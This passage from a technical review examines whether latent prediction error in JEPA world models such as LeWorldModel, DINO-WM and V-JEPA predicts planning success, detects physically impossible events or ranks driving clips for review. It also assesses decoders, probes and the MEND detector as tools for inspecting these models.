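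The shared error was the larger part in 14 of the 16 combinations. In six of those 14, correcting the differences between candidates led to better decisions than correcting the shared error, even though it left more latent error. Ranking the candidates by latent cost then matched how close they physically came to the goal more accurately, and the 30 top-ranked candidates came closer on average.

In an earlier round with 64 starting states, removing the shared error for DINO-WM on Reacher eliminated 92% of the squared error but barely changed the rank correlation between latent cost and physical distance from the goal, which rose from 0.633 to 0.635. Correcting the differences eliminated only 8% of the squared error but raised the correlation to 0.836. The larger round confirmed the advantage of correcting the differences.

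Two of the six combinations involve DreamerV3, on PushT and TwoRoom, so generative training did not prevent the mismatch. However, Min and colleagues measured DreamerV3's errors in its internal state and did not test whether the probabilities it assigns to observations, or the frames it generates, would have revealed the bad rankings. None of the six involves PLDM. LeWorldModel showed the opposite pattern in a separate study, where removing the shared error led to better plans on PushT and Reacher. Which part of the error matters more depends on the model and the setting, and cannot be determined from the total error.

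Squared error can also reward a model for underestimating what its actions do. Let g be the size of the predicted differences between actions divided by their true size, and c the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in exactly the right direction. The error in the differences, relative to their true size, is

1 + g² − 2gc

When predicting five steps ahead on PushT, DreamerV3 had g = 1.00 and c = 0.33, which gives an error of 1.34. Shrinking the predicted differences to a third of their true size would lower the error to 0.89 without improving their direction. This shrinkage resembles the averaging at the fork in the road. When Min and colleagues trained LeWorldModel's predictor further with squared error on PushT, g at 20 steps ahead fell from 0.71 to 0.25, with no clear improvement in direction.

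The error in the differences has not yet proved to be a reliable guide either. Min and colleagues trained 72 versions of LeWorldModel with six objectives. Some objectives reduced this error, most clearly on Reacher, but in the versions they tested with a planner, none produced a confirmed gain in task success over ordinary further training.

### Distances that fail even with perfect predictions

To find out where the rankings go wrong, Min and colleagues scored the same 300 candidates in two ways. The first used LeWorldModel's predicted representations, as its planner does. The second used the encoder's representations of what really happened, which a perfect predictor would output. The table gives the rank correlation of each score with physical distance from the goal.

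| Task | Using predictions | Using real outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.46 | 0.98 |
| PushT | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| TwoRoom | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| Cube | 0.02 | 0.03 |

On Reacher, the encoder keeps nearly all the information needed for the ranking, and the predictor loses about half of it. On Cube, a perfect predictor would not help, because distance in the representation is almost unrelated to the cube's distance from its goal. The other four kinds of model, including DreamerV3, had the same problem on Cube. Latent error cannot reveal this fault, because a perfect predictor would have zero latent error.

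Training reduced latent error much faster than it improved the rankings. Between LeWorldModel's first and tenth epochs on PushT, the error, measured relative to how much the true outcomes differed, fell by 82%, while the correlation using predictions rose from 0.06 to 0.19. On TwoRoom, the error fell by 68%, with no confirmed change in the rankings.

The most extreme case comes from removing SIGReg, the anti-collapse term. Latent error five steps ahead then fell by four orders of magnitude, to about 0.000002, and planning became worse on every task:

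| Task | Success with the anti-collapse term | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| PushT | 92% | 2% |
| TwoRoom | 88% | 40% |
| Reacher | 56% | 18% |
| Cube | 74% | 48% |

Most of these figures come from a single set of 50 attempts, so they are rough, but chance cannot explain a fall from 92% to 2%. The representations have collapsed, which would be obvious from measuring how much they vary, but judged by latent error alone, this model would look like the best one. Success rates can also mislead, because a planner can apparently solve 48% of the Cube tasks with a model that has learned almost nothing.

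### Why a planner finds a model's mistakes

Researchers usually measure latent error on recorded data, where somebody else chose the actions. A planner picks the actions with the lowest predicted cost, which may be low because the plan is good or because the model underestimated it. The more plans the planner compares, the more it favors those whose cost the model underestimates.

Suppose 300 plans are all equally good, and the model's estimates of their costs have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the lowest estimate will be about 2.9 below the true cost. With 9,000 plans, the number that a typical search evaluates, it will be about 3.8 below. The larger search therefore returns a plan with a lower estimated cost, though the plan is no better. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse.

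Pham and Bera (2026), in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, describe a single PushT episode with LeWorldModel, which they chose as an illustration. The planner found actions with a latent cost of 4.40, lower than the 4.75 of an expert's demonstration. As the search progressed, the planner's actions moved further from the expert's, and the largest grew to 2.32 times the size of the expert's largest.

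In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on a larger scale, using DINO-WM on a set of robot-arm tasks called Metaworld. The planner's lowest-cost plan failed on 68 of 112 tasks, and in all 68 the real outcome had a higher latent cost than the model had predicted, by a median factor of 2.3. Across the plans they ran, a randomly chosen success had a lower latent cost than a randomly chosen failure 94% of the time when they computed the cost from real outcomes, but only 54% of the time, close to chance, when they computed it from predictions. Among plans for the same task, the figure from predictions was 25%, so the failure usually had the lower predicted cost.

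A search four times larger lowered the predicted cost on 108 of the 112 tasks but did not clearly help solve them. The number of tasks solved went from 45 to 43 with DINO-WM and from 27 to 34 with a similar model, JEPA-WM, and the second change could easily be due to chance. On a new set of 168 tasks, Jia and colleagues retrieved 30 action sequences from demonstrations of similar movements. Averaging those sequences, without using the world model, solved 127 tasks. Using the model to choose among the same 30 solved at most 87. But the averaging relied on knowing where the robot's hand should end up, and most of its advantage over planning with the model came from placing the hand correctly.

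Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, traced one set of overrated plans to actions unlike any in the training data. They tested JEPA-WM on 24 PushT tasks with two planners, both of which repeated each chosen action five times. One planner carried out its best-scoring plan. It went outside the range of the training data in 35% of its five-step movements and reached a median cost of 0.535, against a predicted 0.132. The other planner carried out the average of its best plans. It left the training range in only 0.7% of movements and reached a cost of 0.081, close to the predicted 0.075.

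In the first planner's runs, high latent error was a good indicator of failure. The median distance between the predicted and reached representations was 0.545 in failed episodes and 0.101 in successful ones. Only six of the 24 episodes succeeded, so the sample is small, but the difference is consistent with the Metaworld results. A model can have a low average error on recorded data and large errors on the plans its planner selects. Comparing each prediction with what then happened can reveal those errors in time to stop the robot from repeating the plan.

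### Failures blamed on the wrong part

When an agent fails a task, the predictor may be wrong, the encoder may have dropped relevant information, the planner may have missed a good plan, or the planning objective may reward the wrong outcome. A success rate does not separate these causes, and researchers have often blamed the model for failures that had other causes.

Yin and colleagues call a failure a search error if another planner would have avoided it with the same model, objective and amount of computation. Any other failure is a model error. The models they studied take actions in blocks of five, but the standard planner draws the five actions independently, so they partly cancel out and the planner explores too small a range of movements. When Yin and colleagues made it draw one action per block and repeat it, failures over 1,188 attempts with three models fell from 135 to 61. Search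 errors therefore made up at least 55% of the original failures, or at least 38% after allowing for chance. A failure still counts as a search error if the model badly overrated a plan that another planner would have avoided, so the 55% includes some failures in which the model was also wrong.

The point at which a planner scores a plan can also matter. Many planners score a plan's final state but carry out only its first part before planning again. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, presented at ICML in 2026, Vesessook and Yang point out that the robot may never reach the state being scored. Planning on PushT and TwoRoom with models like LeWorldModel recovered when the planner instead scored the state at the end of the part the robot carries out. On a deceptive version of TwoRoom, the best cost based on latent distance solved 26.5% of tasks. Giving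 the planner intermediate waypoints raised this to between 78.8% and 92.7%, so the representation was already usable.

Lee, Lee and Choi (2026), in *Stuck in Place*, examined failures that earlier work had attributed to unfamiliar inputs, such as new block shapes or altered colours. The tasks involved pushing a block, and the planner improved its previous plan step by step. In 12 of 15 settings, at least 96% of failures were stalls, in which the block stayed where it was while the model kept predicting progress. Stalls were just as common with familiar shapes and unaltered images. In a typical stall, the pusher moved out and back, the scene did not change, and the planner returned nearly the same plan.

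A monitor that compared predicted with actual progress would detect a stall within a few steps. This evidence that the model was wrong was available during every failed attempt, but the standard planning loop did not use it. Lee and colleagues stored the latent errors from the current attempt and added them to later predictions for similar states and actions, so that a push that had just failed no longer looked promising. This raised success with the T-shaped block from 53% to 69%, and to 79% when they had also trained the model on earlier attempts by its own planner.

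This correction is limited by what the encoder keeps. When Lee and colleagues coloured the block red, a linear probe could recover only 49% of the variance in its angle, down from 95%. Success was 11% with or without the correction, because the stored errors contained little information about the angle. In a maze task, the model predicted the planner's score for standing still almost exactly, but the agent got stuck anyway, because every simple way out first increased its latent distance from the goal.

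Researchers can also give a model too much credit for success. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, Zhang and Li (2026) studied JEPA-WM on PointMaze, where the complete system solved 91% of tasks. When they carried out every plan left at the end of a search, the best-scoring plan succeeded 75.7% of the time and a randomly chosen one 76.9%. The score had helped narrow down the plans earlier in the search, but using it to pick the final plan added nothing, and planning again from new observations corrected many mistakes. With a much smaller search, the best-scoring plan succeeded 56.2% of the time, although at least one of the remaining plans would have worked in 90.3% of cases.

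### An older problem in models trained on likelihood

Researchers knew that prediction error and usefulness could diverge before JEPAs were introduced. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) found that the likelihood a model assigned to the next step, which it was trained to maximise, did not always correlate with how well it controlled a task. They called this problem objective mismatch because researchers optimise one quantity in the hope of improving another. A model can be inaccurate in general but good enough for a particular task, or accurate nearly everywhere but wrong in the few places that decide the outcome. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2024) later surveyed and classified the proposed solutions in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

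A planner can exploit mistakes in any learned model, and a likelihood averaged over recorded data is also poor evidence of how accurate a model is on the unusual plans that a search may choose. So the weak link between latent error and planning success is not in itself a reason to prefer generative models.

JEPAs are distinctive in how much work it takes to interpret their error. Cheung and He's comparison with physical error and Min and colleagues' check of latent distances both relied on the simulator's true states. A team that had camera recordings from a real robot but no measurements of where the objects were could not do either.

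## Surprise tests on staged videos and on driving footage

Developmental psychologists test what infants expect by showing them two nearly identical scenes, one of which contains something impossible, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and is gone when the screen lifts. If the infant looks longer at that scene, they infer that the infant expected the ball to be there. This violation-of-expectation method is easy to adapt to a JEPA. Latent error, which researchers call "surprise" in this setting, replaces looking time. The test needs no decoder and no record of where objects are, but it does require knowing which video in each pair is impossible.

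### V-JEPA on staged pairs

*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to V-JEPA, Meta's JEPA for video. V-JEPA learns by predicting the representations of large blocks masked out of ordinary footage. The researchers gave it the first few frames of a short window, usually 16 frames long, and measured the distance between its predicted representations of the remaining frames and the representations computed from those frames. They then moved the window forward two frames and repeated this. A video's surprise is the average distance over all windows. The model gets a pair right if the impossible video has the higher surprise, which would happen half the time by chance.

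Without any training for the task, V-JEPA got 98% of pairs right on IntPhys, a set of simple simulated scenes. It got 66% right on GRASP, which is also simulated but covers more physical principles, and 62% on InfLevel-lab, which uses real footage. A version trained on only 128 hours of video exceeded 70% on every property in IntPhys.

A smaller V-JEPA did far better than untrained networks at detecting that an object had vanished, but on GRASP it had no significant advantage over them on solidity or collisions. If a model has not learned that walls are solid, its error is about the same whether a ball stops at a wall or passes through it. An observer can find this failure only by comparing the errors on the two videos, and so would miss it with a single unlabeled video.

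VideoMAEv2, which is trained in a similar way but predicts pixels instead of representations, scored only slightly better than untrained networks. So did Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, language models that accept video, when the team asked them which video was impossible. The comparison with VideoMAEv2 is the strongest evidence so far that predicting in representation space can make errors easier to see. The team scored V-JEPA and VideoMAEv2 by the distance between prediction and outcome, and only V-JEPA's distances reliably separated possible videos from impossible ones. A likely reason is that pixel error includes every patch of texture, so a missing ball adds little to the total.

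However, the two models had different training data, and Garrido and colleagues chose the number of context frames that gave each model its best score. A later result also suggests that much of the advantage comes from measuring error in representation space rather than in pixels. In *IntPhys 2*, Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) tested Cosmos, a video generator that predicts compressed codes and then decodes them into frames. On the original IntPhys, Cosmos scored at chance when they compared decoded frames with real ones pixel by pixel, but about 85% when they compared the codes, close to the 87% of the newer V-JEPA 2.

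Cosmos also assigns a probability to each possible code, so the team could have measured surprise with log loss, but they used distance. These comparisons therefore show that pixel distance is a poor measure of surprise, but they don't test how well a generative model's likelihood would measure it.

### Harder videos

Bordes and colleagues built IntPhys 2 because models had nearly solved the original. It has 1,416 photorealistic videos in groups of four. In one group, a ball rolls down a path. Two of the videos have a brick in the way, and the ball either bounces off it or, impossibly, rolls straight through. The other two have no brick, and the ball either rolls on or, impossibly, changes course. Each movement is possible in one setting and impossible in the other, so a model that always gives higher error to one kind of movement gets half the pairs right. The tests focus on objects that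 go out of view, sometimes because the camera moves.

| Model | IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| Cosmos | 85.4% | 49.4% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% | 56.1% |
| People | not given | 96.4% | 92.4% |

The models' main-set scores are the best of roughly a dozen settings, so even random guessing would score somewhat above 50%. On the held-out set, V-JEPA 2's score corresponds to 97 of 172 pairs, and random guessing would do at least as well about one time in twenty. Latent prediction has no clear advantage here over pixel-based or language-based models.

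Limited memory is one likely cause. V-JEPA did best with windows of less than three seconds, although most of these events need a longer memory. Bordes and colleagues also plotted V-JEPA's error over time in one simple scene, using a much longer context. The error rose when the ball entered the picture and sped up, but when the ball should have reappeared, the error was no higher in the impossible videos than in the possible ones.

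They could investigate Cosmos's failure on the same scene more directly by looking at its frames. The ball faded from the decoded copy of the context while it was still visible in the original video. They suspect that the compression step loses small objects, though they call this speculative. V-JEPA's error curve showed that something was missing, but not where in the model the ball had been lost.

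*Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) tested a V-JEPA model trained on video from cameras worn by three young children, and the model also did poorly on IntPhys 2. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) instead trained linear probes to read from frozen representations whether an event was possible, without using prediction error. The probes were right 57.9% of the time with V-JEPA 2 and 49.2% with VideoMAEv2. Probes for changes of colour and brightness, which had four options, were right 97.7% of the time with V-JEPA 2. Either the representation contains little information about whether these events are possible, or a linear probe cannot extract it.

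### Errors that follow the motion

Hristov and colleagues also tested directly whether V-JEPA 2's error tracks physics or movement. They rendered a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. In each setting, the ball either stopped at platform height or kept falling. V-JEPA 2 received the first 12 of 48 frames, which were identical for both endings, so it made the same prediction for both.

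With or without a platform, average error was higher when the ball stopped than when it fell. The prediction was thus closer to a falling ball even when there was a platform to stop it. The team then chose an error threshold on separate scenes and applied it to new ones. The shares below are calculated from the accuracy and false-alarm rates they report.

| What the ball does | Physically possible | Share of clips above the threshold |
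|---|---|---|
| Stops on the platform | Yes | 100% |
| Falls through the platform | No | about 54% |
| Falls through the opening | Yes | about 38% |
| Stops in mid-air over the opening | No | about 99% |

This detector's balanced accuracy would be 81% if it were tested only on the opening. With both settings it is 53.9%, and the threshold wrongly flags about 69% of the physically possible clips. A test without the four-video design that IntPhys shares with its successor could therefore easily mislead. This does not undermine V-JEPA's 98% on IntPhys, because under that design a mere preference for one kind of motion would have scored 50%.

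Another of their experiments used 192 videos of colliding and sliding objects. Replacing a moving clip with one repeated frame usually raised the error, even though a still picture is easy to predict. Shifting the colours of a whole clip lowered it. The encoder processed the complete clip before the predictor received its part, so the predictor was not purely forecasting. Still, a monitor that treated high error as a sign of unexpected events would mistake a frozen camera feed for one.

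V-JEPA represents each patch of the picture separately, so researchers can map where the error occurs. LeWorldModel's single list of 192 numbers does not allow this. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) marked the patches and frames in which each violation becomes visible, then compared the error there with the error over the whole picture. For one V-JEPA model early in training, the two measures disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs. That model was right on fewer than half the pairs by either measure, so much of the disagreement may be noise. By the end of training, the measures agreed on about 89% of pairs.

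Their results for other models are harder to dismiss. On tests of whether objects move along continuous paths, the V-JEPA trained on children's head-camera video scored about 80% when error was averaged over the whole picture, but 54% when error was measured only at the violation. Most of its apparent success came from differences elsewhere in the picture or at other times. A larger V-JEPA improved from 68% to 73% when error was measured only at the violation, so averaging over the picture can also hide a correct signal.

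### Teleported objects and changed colours

Maes and colleagues ran their surprise test on LeWorldModel in three simulated environments, TwoRoom, PushT and Cube. In each, they compared an ordinary run with one in which an object suddenly changed colour and one in which objects jumped to random positions. The jumps raised latent error significantly in all three environments. The colour changes caused a smaller increase that was not significant.

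Two rival models, PLDM and DINO-WM, gave higher error for both kinds of change in TwoRoom and PushT, but neither gave a consistently significant increase for either change in Cube. So the teleported cube that clearly raised LeWorldModel's error might have gone unnoticed with another JEPA.

Maes and colleagues take the weak response to colour as a sign that LeWorldModel is more sensitive to physics than to appearance. That is desirable in these tasks, where colour has no consequences, but it would be a fault where colour matters, as with an alarm lamp. Hristov and colleagues tested LeWorldModel and two other action-conditioned models on 256 episodes per task and found that colour shifts substantially increased error, so the response to colour may be stronger than it first appeared.

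The clearest positive results concern actions. In the same study, all three models had higher error when they received a wrong action while the observed frames stayed the same. *No Gaussian Required* (2026) reports a similar check on PushT and Cube. Replacing either the action or the real outcome with one from a different clip raised the error to between ten and a thousand times its normal level on essentially every clip. These are very large disruptions, and a model could detect the second just by predicting that the scene would stay roughly the same. Still, the results show that latent error can reveal gross mistakes about what an action does.

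### Ranking driving clips

Companies that test self-driving cars record more video than people can watch, and would like software to pick out the clips worth reviewing. In *Asleep at the Wheel*, Pavuluri, Karkhanis and Mushtaque (2026) tried to do this with latent error. They averaged the output of V-JEPA 2's frozen encoder over each pair of frames, which gave 1,024 numbers. Then they hid half of the patches in each pair, encoded it again, and trained a small new predictor to recover the original numbers from the altered ones. They put the clips with high prediction error at the top of the review list.

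They measured the ranking by average precision. For each clip that deserves review, this metric takes the fraction of clips from the top of the list through that clip that deserve review, then averages those fractions. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores roughly the share of review-worthy clips in the whole list.

In the first test, 22 of the 32 review-worthy clips came from two other driving datasets, Waymo and BDD100K. The other ten, and all 32 routine clips, came from nuScenes, the dataset used to train the predictor. Average precision was 0.89, compared with 0.50 for chance. In the second test, all 83 clips came from nuScenes, and 20 of them were review-worthy. With the same trained predictor, average precision fell to 0.29, compared with 0.24 for chance.

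The predictor had mostly learned to recognise nuScenes. The datasets differ in cameras, resolution and colour, and the average error was 0.027 on nuScenes clips and 0.103 on the others. When one clip was drawn at random from each group, the clip from outside nuScenes had the higher error 96.5% of the time. A score that ranked all 22 outside clips first and ordered the nuScenes clips at random would have an average precision of about 0.90, so the predictor could have reached the 0.89 in the first result without any ability to judge what happens on the road. The comparison of photographs with galaxies that supported JEPA-SCORE has a similar weakness, because those collections also differ in almost everything.

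Training the predictor did not help within nuScenes:

| Method | Average precision on the 83 clips |
|---|---|
| Random order | 0.24 |
| Trained predictor | 0.29 |
| Same predictor, untrained | 0.30 |
| Distance from the most similar clips | 0.30 |
| Probe trained on labelled clips | 0.50 |

The probe used the same averaged representations, plus labels for 437 other nuScenes clips. Its score shows that the encoder had kept some of the relevant information, which the prediction error did not reflect. Six of the probe's ten highest-ranked clips deserved review, compared with three of the trained predictor's.

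These figures are imprecise because there were only 20 review-worthy clips. On the larger set of 437 clips, the unlabelled prediction error did somewhat better, scoring 0.32 against 0.21 for chance, so concluding that it carries no signal would be too strong. But the distance from similar clips scored 0.33 on that set, so there is again no sign that prediction added anything.

The study is also a limited test of JEPAs. Pavuluri and colleagues used their own predictor instead of V-JEPA 2's, and it filled in missing patches rather than forecasting what would happen next. Averaging over the picture may have erased the signal from a pedestrian who occupied only a few patches. They tried one encoder and one way of hiding patches. They did not run a generative model on the same clips, so the study does not show whether pixel error or a likelihood would have detected the dangerous moments.

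### Why the pairs work and the road footage does not

Detecting events "worth reviewing" is also a different task from detecting "impossible" ones. Roadworks can be worth reviewing even if every frame is easy to predict, and leaves blowing across an empty road can be hard to predict and of no interest. But the gap between the two sets of results has another cause, which is visible in Garrido and colleagues' data.

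A video's latent error depends both on how hard the scene is to predict in general and on whether anything strange happens in it. The two videos in a staged pair have the same objects, lighting and camera, so subtracting one error from the other cancels the effect of the scene's general difficulty. In the IntPhys tests of whether objects persist, the impossible video's average error was about 0.008 higher than its partner's. Among the possible videos alone, average error had a standard deviation of 0.016, twice that difference, so a violation's effect that is easy to see within a pair is easily lost when comparing unrelated scenes.

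Garrido and colleagues tested the largest V-JEPA on single videos instead of pairs, using a separate IntPhys test set of 3,600 videos per property. The error rate here is the chance that a random possible video scores higher than a random impossible one, so guessing gives 50%.

| Score and comparison | Object permanence | Constant shape | Continuous path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, pairs | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
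| Average error, single videos | 38.3% | 39.2% | 37.1% |
| Highest error, pairs | 4.4% | 4.4% | 12.9% |
| Highest error, single videos | 19.2% | 21.9% | 29.7% |
| People, single videos | 24.0% | 26.0% | 38.0% |

Every row but the last uses the same model and videos. With average error, the failure rate rises from almost zero to nearly 40% when the partner video is removed. Using the highest error in each video instead reverses much of that increase, and the model then does slightly better than people on these simple scenes. But the error also jumps when an ordinary object enters the picture, and the team had to filter out these jumps by trying several context lengths and keeping the lowest error. Such jumps would be frequent in driving footage, where objects enter the picture constantly.

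A driving company has no second recording of the same street without the jaywalker, so it would have to estimate the normal error for each camera, place and type of traffic. Any mistake in that estimate could easily be larger than the effect it was looking for. Pavuluri and colleagues recommend an easier precaution when testing such a system: take both routine and review-worthy clips from every dataset, so that the system can't score well just by recognising the camera.

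## Decoders, probes and error detectors added to a trained model

Liu (2026) argues in *Probing the Latent World* that a JEPA necessarily lacks the "visual verification pathway" of generative models, whose predicted frames anyone can watch, because it predicts in representation space. Researchers have tried to close this gap by adding decoders and probes to trained models, and detectors that score a prediction before the next frame arrives.

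### Eight symbols for V-JEPA 2

Liu distrusts most such tools because they have learned parameters of their own. If a language model attached to a frozen encoder describes a video fluently, much of the description may come from the language model's general knowledge. Liu calls this the attribution problem and proposes a tool that can add very little information of its own, a codebook of eight vectors that each stand for a symbol.

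Liu ran 48 short clips of archery, bowling, kite flying, high jump and marching through a frozen V-JEPA 2. Each clip gave 1,568 representations, one for each small patch of the picture in each pair of frames. Liu used a single trained layer to shrink each representation from 1,024 numbers to 256, then replaced it with the symbol of the nearest codebook vector. Liu trained the codebook without the names of the activities, then tested whether different activities produced different mixtures of symbols.

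The differences were small. One symbol dominated all five activities, accounting for essentially all of archery and about 90% of bowling. The symbols carried 0.036 bits of information about whether a clip showed archery or bowling and 0.117 bits about whether it showed marching or archery, out of a possible 1 bit in each case.

Liu reports very low p-values, but acknowledges that the calculation assumes patches from the same clip are independent and that each activity had only nine or ten clips. If each clip was given its most common symbol, as the paper describes, bowling's remaining 10% is a single clip. Marching had about three such clips in ten and archery had none. Chance would produce a split like this about one time in five. The activities also differ in scenery, since archers stand outdoors and bowlers stand in a lane. This is weak evidence about what V-JEPA 2 represents, and an auditor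 has nothing to inspect in a symbol with no known meaning.

The attribution problem is real, but it has a limit that applies to every tool in this section. Let q be a property of the scene, z its representation, and t(z) the output of a tool that receives only z. On frames that the tool did not train on,

I(q; t(z)) ≤ I(q; z)

where I is mutual information. A tool's prior knowledge lets it guess what is usual, but cannot make its output follow changes that the representation omits. If a decoder draws the lamp lit when it is lit and dark when it is dark, on new frames, then the encoder kept the lamp. An ordinary probe tested on new frames passes this test as well as Liu's codebook does.

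### Decoders trained afterwards

*LePlanner* (Bansal, Naphade and colleagues, 2026) replaces LeWorldModel's slow search over action sequences with a learned controller, and trains image decoders to show what the controller predicts. The decoders play no part in choosing actions.

To measure how far they could trust the pictures, Bansal and colleagues compared each decoder with a baseline that always outputs the average frame. The TwoRoom decoder's squared error was 324 times lower than the baseline's. For PushT, the error on fresh frames was only 3.7 times lower. They consider the PushT decoder good enough to locate the block and the pusher, but warn against treating blur in its pictures as evidence about the world model.

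They then put three pictures side by side: the real frame, the same frame after encoding and decoding, and the decoded prediction. The last two pass through the same decoder, so a difference between them comes from the predictor. Cheung and He's comparison of physical errors relies on the same idea.

In one TwoRoom episode, the re-encoded pictures matched the real ones throughout, but the predicted agent stalled against the dividing wall while the real agent went through the door. The latent error rose from 0.10 in the first block of five actions to about 1.85, although padding makes the later blocks hard to compare with the first. Anyone looking at the picture can tell that the model has the agent stuck at the wall, which the latent error alone would not reveal. The controller replanned from new observations and still reached the goal.

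Bansal and colleagues go too far in attributing any difference between the real frame and the re-encoded one to the decoder, because no decoder can restore a lamp that the encoder dropped. Comparing the three pictures separates the predictor's errors from everything else, but it doesn't show whether the decoder is weak or the encoder lost something.

Cheung and He recovered nearly all the variation in the block's position and angle from the released PushT model, so most of the blur probably comes from the image decoder. The almost perfect TwoRoom pictures show that the encoder kept nearly everything visible, which is easier in a scene with two rooms, a door and an agent than in a street scene.

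### Good pictures and failed plans

A prediction can also decode well in a system that controls its robot badly. In *Mind the Gap*, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) added a second predictor to LeWorldModel that predicts further ahead at a time. A planner uses it to choose subgoals, and the original planner then steers towards them. This was meant to help with distant goals, but success on PushT fell from 52.7% to 38.7% for goals 50 steps away and from 18.0% to 15.3% for goals 75 steps away.

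Caselli and colleagues trained a decoder to check whether the representations had lost visual information. Pictures decoded from real representations had a structural similarity of 0.991 with the true frames, where 1 means identical. Pictures decoded from predicted representations scored 0.983. They conclude that the failures more likely came from planning or the choice of subgoals than from representations that lacked useful content.

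The score for predictions is less reassuring than it looks, for three reasons. First, most of a PushT frame never changes, so similarity scores run high. In Bansal and colleagues' frames, always outputting the average image gives a typical error of only 7% of the brightness range. Second, Caselli and colleagues trained their decoder partly on predicted representations, paired with the frames that actually followed, so it could learn to correct the predictor's recurring errors. Third, the predictions they scored used recorded actions, while the planner chooses its own.

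The problem was the planner's choices. When the long-stride predictor received recorded actions, its first subgoal lay at a squared distance of 0.081 from the recorded state and its second at 0.216. With the planner's choices, the distances were 0.347 and 0.011. The planner had found steps that seemed to end almost exactly at the goal but went through a poor intermediate state. Decoded pictures of these planned subgoals were blurred, and it was hard to tell where the block was supposed to be.

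The decoder helped expose the fault once the researchers applied it to the representations the planner was using. When they kept the search close to recorded actions, the decoded subgoals became sharper and success at 50 steps rose to 48.7%, and to 64.0% when the planner also fixed its list of subgoals at the start of the episode. The decoded images are selected examples, though, and Caselli and colleagues did not measure how often a blurred subgoal preceded a failure.

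### What a decoded picture can establish

A decoder trained on squared error learns to draw the average of all the training frames that share a representation:

D(z) = E[x | f(x) = z]

If the encoder dropped the coin-flip lamp, every decoded picture shows it half lit, which might make a viewer suspicious. If it dropped the alarm that is lit 1% of the time, every picture shows the alarm at 1% of its brightness, so the viewer sees a plausible room in which the alarm looks off, even when it is on.

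A diffusion decoder would make the picture sharper but no more informative. It draws one plausible frame instead of an average, so it would show a fully lit alarm in about one picture out of a hundred, whether or not the real alarm was lit. Drawing many pictures from one representation would help, because the details that vary between them are the ones the representation does not determine. This works only if the decoder has correctly learned how often each detail occurs.

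An accurate decoded picture does not show that the planner uses every detail in it. LeWorldModel's planner compares representations by squared distance, and the decoder can amplify differences that hardly affect that distance. Suppose that moving a block across the table shifts one number in the representation by 1, and turning the block around shifts another by 0.01. A good decoder can draw both the position and the angle exactly, but the move adds 10,000 times as much to the squared distance as the turn, so the planner would accept a plan that leaves the block facing the wrong way.

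### Probes and a missing ball

A probe gives a narrower result that is easier to measure. Pendharkar used one to show that a JEPA had dropped the flickering patch, and Lee and colleagues used one to show that recolouring a block made its angle hard to recover. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (Zhu, Penachio and colleagues, 2026) calls the general problem "physical representation laziness". The encoder's representations vary enough to satisfy an anti-collapse term such as SIGReg, but they omit physical quantities that the task depends on.

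Zhu and colleagues trained LeWorldModel on a scene with a red ball that moves only when the agent pushes it and one or more other balls that bounce around by themselves. The agent must bring the red ball to a target without hitting the others. After training, the researchers compared pairs of frames to check whether a larger difference in a ball's position went with a larger distance between the frames' representations. With one bouncing ball, the rank correlation was 0.423 for that ball and −0.010 for the red one.

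| Bouncing balls | Correlation for the red ball | Tasks solved | Tasks solved with extra position training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.010 | 1.1% | 92.4% |
| 3 | −0.004 | 2.7% | 81.2% |
| 6 | 0.017 | 1.9% | 67.2% |

The last column comes from models that Zhu and colleagues trained with a small additional network to recover the balls' positions from the representation. They discarded this network after training, so the improvement came from a better world model. It involved a tradeoff similar to the one Levy and colleagues found in their collages. With one bouncing ball, that ball's correlation fell from 0.423 to 0.325 as the red ball's rose.

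Their evidence of laziness is a correlation between distances, which is weaker evidence than a trained probe would give. Suppose a representation has 128 independent numbers of equal scale, as in these models, and two of them hold the red ball's coordinates. A linear probe could read the position perfectly, but the correlation would be only about 0.12, because the other 126 numbers contribute nearly all the distance. The measured correlations are lower than that, and the planner almost always failed, so the red ball's position was probably missing or badly scrambled. But a correlation near zero does not prove that a property is absent, since LeWorldModel solved 84.8% of tasks on Reacher and 66.4% on Cube with correlations of 0.010 and 0.020.

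A trained probe has a milder version of the same weakness. High accuracy on new frames shows that the representation contains the property, but not that the planner uses it. Low accuracy may only mean that the probe is too simple, a doubt that also applied to Hristov and colleagues' results on impossible events.

### MEND and predictions that cannot come true

In *MEND*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) try to detect bad predictions before the real next frame arrives, without using labelled errors. They call a predicted representation a latent hallucination if it has negligible probability under the environment's true dynamics. One kind is an unreachable state, which no action could produce from the current state, such as an agent halfway through a wall. The other is an incorrect action outcome, which only a different action could have produced, such as a car on the right branch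 when the driver steers left.

Bayes' rule splits the probability of a predicted representation ẑ, given the present representation z and the action a, along the same lines:

p(ẑ | z, a) ∝ p(ẑ | z) · p(a | z, ẑ)

The factor p(ẑ | z) is low for unreachable states, and p(a | z, ẑ) is low when the action does not fit the outcome. MEND uses only p(ẑ | z). It trains a network to estimate the score, the direction in which the log probability rises fastest, and never computes the probability itself.

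For training, Alrasheed and colleagues take a real transition from z to z′, add random noise to z′, and have the network s point back towards where it was:

loss = E[σ² ‖s(z′ + σε | z, σ) + ε/σ‖²]

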